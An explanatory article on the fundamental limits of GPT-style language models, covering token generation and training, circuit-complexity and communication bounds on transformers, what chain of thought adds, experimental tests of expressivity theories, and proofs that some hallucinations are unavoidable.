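# Evidence for fundamental limits of current AI methods, and of text generators such as the GPT series

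## What text generators are, and what would count as a fundamental limit

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, which lets it generate text. The best-known family is GPT ("generative pre-trained transformer"), made by the American company OpenAI and used in its chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers have long argued that such programs have fundamental limits, meaning tasks they cannot do however much their size, data or computing power increases. Some of the arguments are mathematical proofs, while others rely on experiments, benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) or the way performance has grown with computing power.

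Claims on the two sides can sound far apart. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues wrote in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that the gains of large language models (LLMs) are "bounded by five fundamental limitations". A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The two statements need not conflict, because a very capable system can still have tasks it will never do. Whether they do conflict depends on which system and which task each is about.

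### How a GPT model produces text

A GPT model reads and writes tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a help page for the public, uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.70, "around" 0.15, "back" 0.10, and everything else 0.05 together (the numbers are invented). The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.70 selects "right", and anything from there up to 0.85 selects "around". If the draw is 0.78, the text now ends in "turned around", and the model computes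 new probabilities for what comes next, perhaps 0.50 for "and", 0.30 for a full stop, and 0.20 for everything else. The continuation "around and" therefore has a probability of 0.15 × 0.50, or 7.5%. The process repeats until the software selects a special token that marks the end. A second run may well give "right", which is why the same question can get different answers.

The network inside the loop is a transformer, a design in which each position in the text gathers information from earlier positions through a fixed number of layers. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The first GPT had twelve layers. The computation for each token passes through the same number of layers, whether the token finishes a nursery rhyme or answers a hard arithmetic problem.

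### How OpenAI trains one

The probabilities come from the network's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, set out the recipe for what people now call GPT-1. Its first stage, pretraining, looks for weights Θ that make the following sum over a body of text as large as possible:

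Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token that actually comes next, and the k tokens before it are the context available to the model. In the example above, if the training text continues with "right", the penalty is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If it continues with "back", the penalty is −ln 0.10, about 2.30, and training shifts the weights to make "back" slightly more likely in similar contexts. Radford and colleagues trained their model this way on about 7,000 unpublished books, in stretches of 512 tokens. By the end, its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 18 equally likely tokens. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given.

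Post-training then changes how the model behaves. OpenAI trained GPT-1 further on labelled examples of one task at a time, and GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used examples of good answers and human ratings so that the model would answer a question, where a base model might continue with more questions.

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that has changed the most. The model tries many answers or actions, and those that score well become more likely. The score may come from a human rating or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI uses this method to train its reasoning models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that these models can produce a long internal chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model writes and then reads back, before they reply. Because the model has a fixed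 number of layers, each forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Writing a thousand tokens of working adds a thousand forward passes, each of which can use what the earlier ones wrote.

Text generators in 2026 still produce their output one token at a time. After reinforcement learning, however, their probabilities no longer estimate how a human author would have continued; they favour tokens that led to high scores during that training. The common remark that these systems "only predict the next word" is therefore partly right.

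A model runs inside a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes one such harness, the coding tool Codex. A model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. In earlier versions of Codex, the model had to summarize a long session each time the window filled, and each summary could lose the reason a fix had failed. Codex now lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. The same system can operate a computer through its screen, and it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of such work, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-3, by contrast, only continued the text a user typed, with no hidden reasoning, tools or second try.

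### From GPT-1 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, with 117 million weights. GPT-2 followed in 2019, with 1.5 billion weights and 8 million web pages of training text, and GPT-3 in 2020, with 175 billion weights. ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022, running GPT-3.5. GPT-4 came in March 2023, and OpenAI never disclosed its size. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and in August 2025 GPT-5 succeeded both the GPT and reasoning lines. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the current top of the series, on 17 November, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The context window has grown from 512 tokens in GPT-1 to 1,050,000 in GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers. That page also lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", none of which switches reasoning off. A theorem about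 what a transformer can do in one forward pass therefore describes only one component of the product OpenAI sells.

### A sentence with three blanks

A usable claim about a limit specifies what kind of system, with what resources, cannot do what task. If any of these is missing, people will make different assumptions about it.

In a shell game with five cups, a ball starts under one cup, and the cups are then swapped in pairs ("second and fifth, first and third"). Given the starting cup and the list of swaps, can a GPT model work out where the ball ends up, an answer that takes a single token?

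Under a widely believed conjecture about circuit complexity, a transformer that must answer in one forward pass cannot track the ball through lists of every length, because it has a fixed number of layers. The same model can do it by writing a chain of thought, noting the ball's position after each swap and working out each position from the one before. The length of its output is then the limit. GPT-6 Astra can output at most 128,000 tokens at once, so at one token per swap it cannot finish a list of 200,000. In a harness, the model can write a ten-line program that handles a million swaps in about a second. The limit does not apply to machine learning in general, or to computers in general. The task is trivial for a computer, and a recurrent network, an older design that updates a stored state as each input arrives, can do it without a harness because it only has to store a number from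 one to five.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Because the proof covers all computers, the limit applies to every GPT model, both in a single forward pass and in any wider setting. A proof that covers only a single forward pass does not establish a limit in the wider settings.

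Whether a claimed limit holds depends just as much on the resources the model is allowed. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out the logic of a program without its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Allowing up to four attempts was therefore enough to solve most of the 12% that it failed at first. The claim must also define the task, and words like "reason" or "understand" don't do that unless someone specifies the inputs, their maximum length, and how often the answer must be right.

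### Four meanings of "cannot"

Even with the blanks filled, "cannot" is ambiguous. Consider a piano student who cannot play a certain piece.

Some tasks may be impossible for a network under any setting of its weights, which is a limit of expressivity. Similarly, a piano student whose hand spans eight white keys cannot play a one-handed stretch of ten, however they move their fingers.

A student whose hand is large enough still cannot learn a piece they have never heard by practising on an electric keyboard with the power off. They can make the right movements, but they have no way to distinguish them from the wrong ones. A model has the same problem, called a failure of learnability, when suitable weights exist but training on any feasible amount of similarly uninformative data will not find them.

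A text generator may also fail at a task because present training does not find the solution, though another method might.

A method may be able to find a solution but take too much training to do so. Similarly, a musician may have the right conditions to learn a piece but need ten years of practice at four hours a day, when the recital is in June.

If no setting of a network's weights does a task, no training will find one. But training can also miss weights that would work, so one model's failure doesn't show that this kind of network can't do the task. People often confuse the two. They also make the opposite mistake of assuming that if suitable weights exist, training will find them. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language-model theory, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) count about 33 years between the universal approximation theorem of 1989, which says neural networks can represent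 any continuous function, and ChatGPT, which they call the definitive proof of that potential. The theorem puts no limit on the network's size and gives no way to find the weights, and the progress over those 33 years was mostly in learning how to find them.

Cost is the least stable of the four. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The two releases were eleven weeks apart. In the piano example, the equivalent of a harness is a second player who takes the two notes the student's hand does not reach.

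### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof about a network design can establish that no setting of the weights will make it perform a given task. Such a proof applies only to that design, and many depend on an unproved conjecture. Theorems about computability and about learning from examples cover far more systems, but they usually rely on tasks that few people would ever set. An experiment shows that a particular model failed on particular problems, and a careful experiment that changes one feature of the problem at a time can also show why. A benchmark records how well a model scored on a particular date. Measurements of long tasks test whether small errors accumulate until the work is useless. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power. They are mainly evidence about the resources needed to reduce error, and only for as long as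 the curve holds.

A single success refutes the claim that no system of a given kind can solve a given problem, but a thousand failures do not prove it, because a new training method might succeed. A success does not refute the claim if the model had memorised the answer, or if the claim covers more than was tested. For example, solving a list of 10,000 swaps does not show that a system can solve lists of every length.

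### A sweeping claim, part by part

Mohsin and colleagues' five limitations are hallucination (plausible false statements that a model presents as fact), poor use of long contexts, weak reasoning, fragile retrieval of documents, and a poor fit between images and language. They trace all five to common roots in the theory of computation, information and learning. They write of limits that "no (present) architecture, scale, or optimization can overcome", but the word "present" makes it unclear whether those limits also apply to future architectures. Some of their results hold for every future architecture, while others were findings about the models available at the time.

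Their first three theorems, on hallucination, are of the widest kind. Their paper notes that the first two do not depend on the network design or the training procedure, and the third rests on the halting problem. These are limits on computers, so they apply equally to a chess program. They do not show how often someone who asks ChatGPT about a medicine will get a wrong answer.

The fourth theorem concerns how much data a model needs to learn *m* yes-or-no facts with no pattern among them, like the birthdays of strangers. According to the theorem, getting the error rate down to ε with confidence 1 − δ takes on the order of (*m*/ε²) log(*m*/δ) training examples. This is too pessimistic, because the proof treats a standard bound on how many examples are enough as a bound on how many are necessary. If the examples are correct, a learner that simply remembers each one will have seen every fact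 after about *m* ln(*m*/δ) random draws. For an error rate of 1%, the extra factor of 1/ε² inflates the requirement 10,000 times. The weaker claim that a patternless fact has to be somewhere in the data still holds. A model without tools also has to store the fact in its weights, but a model with a search tool can look it up. Mohsin and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces such errors but deny that it can remove them all.

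They argue that training rewards likely text and doesn't explicitly penalize bad reasoning. This is true of pretraining, but reinforcement learning on checked answers provides at least part of that penalty, so more evidence is needed before the argument can apply to reasoning models.

They argue that models with context windows of 128,000 tokens make effective use of far fewer. OpenAI has since tested GPT-6 Astra on texts of between 512,000 and a million tokens, with a task that requires picking out one of eight near-identical items. It scored 96.3%, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. Because the shortfall shrank from 26 points to under 4 in one generation, it was not inherent to language models. But finding an item is easier than reasoning over the whole text, so this result does not fully answer their argument.

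## What a transformer can and cannot compute

In each layer of a transformer, all positions gather information at the same time. Because the number of layers is fixed, a longer text adds parallel work but no sequential steps. In the shell game, each swap acts on the result of the previous one, so a list of a thousand swaps seems to require a thousand steps in order. Some tasks that look sequential can be split into parallel pieces, but others seemingly cannot. Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts tasks by the resources they need, uses circuits to describe this difference.

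### Circuits of fixed depth

A circuit is a diagram of gates that each turn some bits into one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists give each task a family of circuits, one for every length n, and ask how fast the circuits grow as n increases.

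The class AC0 contains the tasks that circuits can do at the same depth for every input length n. A gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of n. A single OR gate can check whether a string of bits contains a 1, but AC0 circuits cannot decide whether most of the bits are 1s (majority) or whether the number of 1s is odd (parity). The class TC0 adds a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates let a circuit count, so TC0 contains both majority and parity. In NC1, a gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of layers.

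Each class contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. Most believe that TC0 is also smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that TC0 might even equal P, the class of all tasks that a computer can do in a number of steps bounded by a power of n.

Their survey also explains how to turn a transformer into a circuit by replacing each operation in a layer with a small circuit that does the same thing. The hardest operation is attention, in which a position scores the others for relevance and takes an average weighted by the scores. Majority gates can compute the necessary sums in constant depth. The number of layers is also constant, so stacking their circuits keeps the total depth constant.

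### Bounds on a single forward pass

Hahn (2019) proved the first limits of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The strongest of them concern hard attention, a simplification in which each position attends only to the single highest-scoring position. Hahn showed how to fix a small fraction of the input symbols so that they attract nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Parity depends on every bit, so in a long enough string, flipping a bit the network ignores changes the right answer but not the network's. A similar argument shows that hard attention cannot check whether the brackets in a long string match.

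Transformers used in practice have soft attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Hahn proved a weaker result for these, that changing one symbol shifts the final activation by at most a constant divided by the length of the input. A plain average shows why, since flipping one bit changes the average of five bits by 0.2 but the average of a thousand bits by only 0.001. The network's confidence therefore drifts towards chance as strings get longer, though a very small difference can still put the output on the right side of a threshold.

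*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy. Adding layer normalization, a standard step that rescales activations, brings the transformer's uncertainty arbitrarily close to zero. Soft attention can therefore express parity, although papers still cite parity as a limit on what it can express.

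The best-known bound comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They assume that every number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. That is enough to point to any position in the text, but too little to pack a long text into one vector. They proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. If TC0 is smaller than P, no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations, and if TC0 is smaller than the larger class NP, none can decide for every logical formula whether it has a solution. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. The title refers to the tradeoff between these limits and the parallel processing that makes it practical to train these networks at a large scale.

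The result depends on the assumed precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the bound tightens from TC0 to AC0 if the number of bits is fixed. Earlier theorists had shown that a transformer with unlimited precision can carry out any computation. Log precision falls between these, and most of the field has adopted it as the realistic choice.

David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking permutations of five objects, as in a shell game with five cups, is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no fixed transformer can follow the ball through lists of shuffles of every length in one pass. If the two classes are equal, this argument against transformers fails. Hahn had already pointed out that it would be hard to avoid relying on such a conjecture, because a proof that soft attention cannot evaluate every logical formula correctly would itself separate two classes whose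 relation has been open for decades.

Multi-digit addition is in AC0, the smallest of the three classes, so no circuit bound rules it out. But *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the things that transformers of constant depth cannot compute.

### Looking something up twice

Another line of proof counts the bits that can pass through a layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires function composition, which here means looking up John's mother and then using that result to look up her profession.

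Their proof splits the prompt among three people who can compute as much as they like but send only limited messages. Grace knows the mothers, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier knows that the question is about John. Grace and Faye can each send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question depends on Helen, so she has to send enough information for Xavier to look up anyone's profession. With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and identifying one takes n log₂ n bits.

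An attention layer is in Faye's position. The weights it puts on the profession sentences depend on the word "John" but not on the sentences about mothers. Each of its H attention heads (separate copies of the attention operation) passes on d numbers and a scaling factor, at p bits each. If H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes give a wrong answer.

Suppose the layer has 96 heads, with 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. It can then pass on 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and the theorem starts to apply at about 14,350 people. At 20,000 people, its formula gives an error rate of at least 10%, averaged over all possible lists and questions. Someone could test a limit at this size, but the theorem covers only a single layer. A network with two layers can fetch Helen's name in the first and her profession in the second. Peng and colleagues suspected that deeper transformers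 share the weakness, and gave some examples of language models getting such questions wrong, but the theorem does not prove that they do.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the argument to any constant number of layers, using a longer chain of dependent lookups. Its bound was the first such bound that didn't rely on an unproved conjecture. It avoids the obstacle Hahn described because it applies only to decoder-only transformers like GPT, in which each position has access to just the text before it.

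The theorem covers only very large inputs. It applies when Hdp is at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, so for two layers of the dimensions above, n would need more than 1,300 digits. The result matters a great deal to complexity theorists, who had no unconditional bound before it, but it is hardly relevant to whether GPT-6 Astra will mix up the relationships in a family tree.

### What writing the steps down adds

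All of these bounds assume that the model produces its answer in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal said explicitly that their setting excludes models that take their own output as input.

To find the parity of the bits 1 0 1 1 0, a model with a chain of thought can write the running parity after each bit: 1 1 0 1 1. The first 1 makes the count of 1s odd, so the model writes 1. The 0 changes nothing. The next 1 makes the count even, the one after makes it odd again, and the last 0 doesn't change it. The final symbol, 1, is the answer, since the string has three 1s. Each step needs only the previous symbol and one new bit, however long the string is. The same method worked for the shell game, with the ball's position in place of the parity.

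How much this helps depends on how many tokens the model may write. The table combines results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collected with one that Yuan and colleagues report, all for networks with log precision.

| Tokens of working, for an input of length n | What a transformer can then compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed number of memory states, such as parity or the shell game; nothing that takes a Turing machine more than about n² steps |
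| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the class P |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

(The middle two rows assume a variant of attention that averages equally over the highest-scoring positions. The others hold for ordinary soft attention.)

The proofs for the lower rows have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. At each step the transformer writes down the machine's state, the symbol the machine leaves on the tape and the direction the head moves. It doesn't store the tape itself, so to find the symbol in the current cell, it adds up all the past moves to work out where the head is, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol written then.

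### What chain of thought leaves in place

One remaining limit is the amount of computation the extra forward passes require. Theorists have begun to prove the minimum number of tokens that particular algorithms need, and Peng and colleagues showed that a single layer needs far more tokens as the chain of lookups gets longer. A task that extra tokens make possible can still require more computation than a given budget allows.

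Finite precision also limits what a transformer can produce. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) observed that a network with finite precision can distinguish only a limited number of prompts. If it always picks the most likely next token, it cannot produce more different texts than that. For a prompt of m positions, each a vector of d numbers, the paper puts the maximum number of texts at (1 + 2r/ε)ᵈᵐ, where r is the largest size an internal vector can have and ε is the smallest difference the network registers. The longest length at which the network can still produce every possible text therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt. In the paper's experiments, the bound was within a factor of ten of what transformers could produce.

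Part of this is true of any deterministic program, which can produce at most one output for each input. Meyer and colleagues go further and prove that a given transformer can produce only a finite set of texts, even with prompts of any length and unlimited computation. Their proof assumes fixed precision, while the results in the table let precision grow with the length of the text, so it does not contradict the table's last row. A GPT model runs on chips with fixed precision, so strictly speaking it is a finite machine, like a laptop.

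The third limit, which probably matters most in practice, is about learning. The theorems in the table show that suitable weights exist, but they leave open whether a model trained on short chains of thought will generate longer ones correctly, a problem called length generalization. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with an idealized learner that picks the simplest transformer consistent with everything it has seen up to some length. They proved that if the model writes its working in a fixed, finite set of symbols, the procedures this learner is guaranteed to extend to longer inputs all stay within TC0. By that stricter standard, chain of thought loses the advantage that earlier theorists had credited it with.

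They attribute the difficulty to two operations, copying arbitrary strings and finding an item by its position. The running parity above needs the second, because the model has to find the fortieth bit to write the fortieth symbol. Kraus and colleagues proposed a different trace. The model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops once it has written one more symbol than there are 1s in the input. For 1 0 1 1 0 it writes four symbols, ending with "odd". With this trace, the model only has to compare two counts, which transformers do well at any length.

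For harder tasks, they added signposts, which are unique marker tokens attached to each item so that the model can refer to it by name. They proved that their idealized learner can learn any computation if the supply of signposts grows with the input and the trace records each change of value. A real model has a limited context window, so a limited supply is enough for it.

Kraus and colleagues tested this on small transformers of the GPT-2 design, with 25 million weights, trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested on up to 60. On parity, an ordinary step-by-step trace failed beyond the training lengths, while the even-odd trace kept working at double the length. In the five-object permutation task, signposts allowed the model to handle inputs about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved it further. Signposts also helped three openly available language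 models, including Meta's Llama 3.3, when the examples in the prompt included them. These results show that the format of a model's working can determine whether a procedure extends to longer inputs. The experiments did not test current reasoning models, which can develop their own formats through reinforcement learning.

### Seven theories against experiment

These theorems each rest on their own assumptions. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson checked how well seven theories predict what transformers do in 19 task settings. The tasks ranged from checking whether all bits are 1 to finding a path through a network of nodes. Where the literature had no prediction for a theory and a task, they worked one out, in several cases with a new proof.

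They ran three experiments. In the first, they trained small four-layer transformers on each task and tested them on new inputs of the same size, for sizes from 8 to 256. In the second, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and positional encoding (the way a transformer represents the order of tokens). In the third, they tested five existing language models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sizes up to 128 with reasoning switched off. A task counted as easy if at least one trained network or model reached 90% accuracy at the largest size. For most tasks, accuracy was scaled so that guessing scored zero.

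| Theory | Predicts that a task is easy if… | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | it depends on the order of symbols, without repeating cycles such as odd and even | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | circuits of constant depth can do it | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | such circuits can do it with majority gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
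| C-RASP | a program that only counts earlier symbols can do it | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | many computers with small memories can do it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | a fixed amount of information has to pass from the start of the text to the rest | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | few single-bit changes would alter the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

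The figures count correct predictions. Sensitivity has smaller totals because it applies only to tasks on plain strings of bits.

C-RASP did best overall, but it wrongly classified a simple lookup as hard, even though small transformers learned it at every size. The theories built on hard attention wrongly classified majority as hard, but transformers learned it and generalized to inputs eight times longer than any in training.

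If anything, the right-hand column overstates how well the theories did. Only 2 of the 17 settings were easy for the language models, so predicting "hard" every time would have scored 15, more than any of the seven theories. The same strategy would have scored 11 of 19 in the first experiment and 10 of 16 in the second, where C-RASP clearly beats it.

Across the seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were right more often than predictions that a task is easy. The "hard" predictions were right 34 times out of 40 in the first experiment, 27 out of 34 in the second and 38 out of 40 in the third. The "easy" predictions were right 47 times out of 83, 33 out of 68 and 11 out of 69. Altabaa and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. An "easy" prediction often rests on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, and training may never find them. In other cases, as with TC0, "easy"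 means only that the theory has not ruled the task out.

A theory can also correctly predict that a task is hard, but for the wrong reason. Four of the theories predicted that parity would be hard, three of them because their model of a transformer cannot express it. But Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that a real transformer can. Altabaa and colleagues found that their networks could not even fit the training data. The networks went through 65,536 training examples eight times, and although there are only 256 possible eight-bit strings, their accuracy on those examples was between 49.7% and 59.1%, where guessing gives about 50%. The most likely explanation, which also underlies the sensitivity theory, is that flipping any bit of the input flips the answer, and this makes the good settings of the weights so isolated that gradual adjustment does not reach them.

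Other failures were also failures of learnability. The small networks could not learn to say whether a particular link appears in a list when training gave feedback only on their final answer. When training also gave feedback on whether each link in the list was the right one, and the question came before the list, networks of nearly every size learned the task. In binary addition, results varied widely between runs of the same network and improved with more data, which would not happen if expressivity were the limit.

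The language models often failed where small transformers succeeded. Without reasoning, they could not reliably identify the symbol at a given position in a sequence of 128, while the four-layer transformers learned to do this with 256 symbols. These much smaller networks have the same basic design, so the design does not explain the failure. The cause must lie in how companies train the language models or feed text into them.

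Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning set to medium. It solved most of the task settings up to size 128, except for bracket matching, binary addition and one task that combines three lookups. Parity and both path-finding tasks were no longer among the failures. GPT-5 probably failed bracket matching because of the awkward answer format, which required listing every symbol that could legally come next at every point in the string. In binary addition, between 3% and 25% of the responses hit the token limit, depending on the format, but GPT-5 would still have failed the task if those responses were excluded. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the study did not include any GPT-6 models.

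### How large the inputs have to be

A circuit bound applies to one defined kind of network as the input length n grows indefinitely. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their bound leaves open what a transformer can do when n is small, and "small" can include a wide range of lengths.

In the shell game, a network doesn't have to follow the swaps one at a time. It can work out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, all pairs at once, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. This halves the list each round, so a million swaps take 20 rounds. GPT-3 had 96 layers, or more than four per round. A network of that depth could in principle have weights that let it track the ball through any list that fits in GPT-6 Astra's context window of about a million tokens, in one forward pass and with no chain of thought. This would not contradict the conjecture about TC0 and NC1, because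 the network would still fail on some much longer list that doesn't fit in the context window.

Even a bound that applies at a practical size covers only a single forward pass, not a whole product such as ChatGPT. If a transformer can write out unlimited intermediate steps and its numerical precision can grow, it has only the limits that hold for every computer.

Training is the more immediate obstacle. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers never learned to chain three lookups, even in strings of eight symbols, although there are weights that would let them do it.

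## Proofs that some false answers are unavoidable

The circuit bounds concern answers that a model could work out from its input, which excludes facts such as a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

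Theorists have tried to prove that no one can remove such hallucinations completely. Some of the proofs are statistical and give a minimum error rate for one kind of model. Others come from the theory of computation and cover every computer program, but give no minimum error rate.

### Generating statements and judging them

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argued that a model that predicts text well can be expected to generate some false statements, even under ideal conditions. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived this result from a more general idea and extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

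The idea is that anyone who has a text generator also has a judge of whether statements are true. They can look up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and accept the statement if the probability is high enough. Suppose they test this judge on a mixture in which half the statements are true ones, drawn as in the training text, and half are plausible false ones picked at random. If the judge does badly, the generator must produce errors:

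err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the test statements that the judge gets wrong (the letters stand for "Is It Valid?").
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements the judge accepts and the total probability that those statements have in the training text.

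If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for favoring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. With one true date and 364 false ones, the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the judge rejects them all and δ is zero. The judge is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

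The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake. Each false statement that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Now suppose the true statements that the judge rejects make up 30% of the training text. To within δ, the model must then also give 30% of its own probability to statements below the threshold. The true ones among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false statements.

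This argument applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text, including methods that don't use transformers or predict one word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

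The errors fall on people the training text never mentions. They need not fall on people mentioned once, since a model can memorise those dates. The proportion of facts that appear only once can be used to estimate how often unmentioned people come up, a method Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. A statement removed at random from the data has a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. A new statement from the same source is almost equivalent to the removed one, so it too has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new.

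The judge can be right every time about birthdays in the training text, but for the other 20% it can do no better on average than a coin toss, so err_iiv is about 10%. Each question has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.5% − δ, or about 19.5% − δ.

The full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N to allow for luck in which N statements the training text contains. For 100 million statements this is about 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a minimum of 18% − δ. For 100,000 statements it is 33 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. One version of the 2023 theorem has a similar weakness. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version guarantees nothing when the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out, though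 a further assumption about probabilities avoids this.

The theorem assumes that all the training text is true. Real text contains mistakes, which models can repeat, so the bound is, if anything, too low. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about celebrities would see an error rate below 20%, because models seldom get a date wrong when it appears many times in the training text.

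Some hallucinations come from a model's weaknesses rather than from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out in its chain of thought and reliably got the right answer, 1. The same inequality covers such cases, since a model that cannot distinguish correct letter counts from wrong ones will also generate wrong ones. A better model removes this kind of error, but no model can work out a birthday that it has no information about.

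### Why the bound does not cover every system

The inequality holds for any model, but it only guarantees errors when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. If a model gives the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up a little would improve its predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements.

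A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Weather forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 70% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

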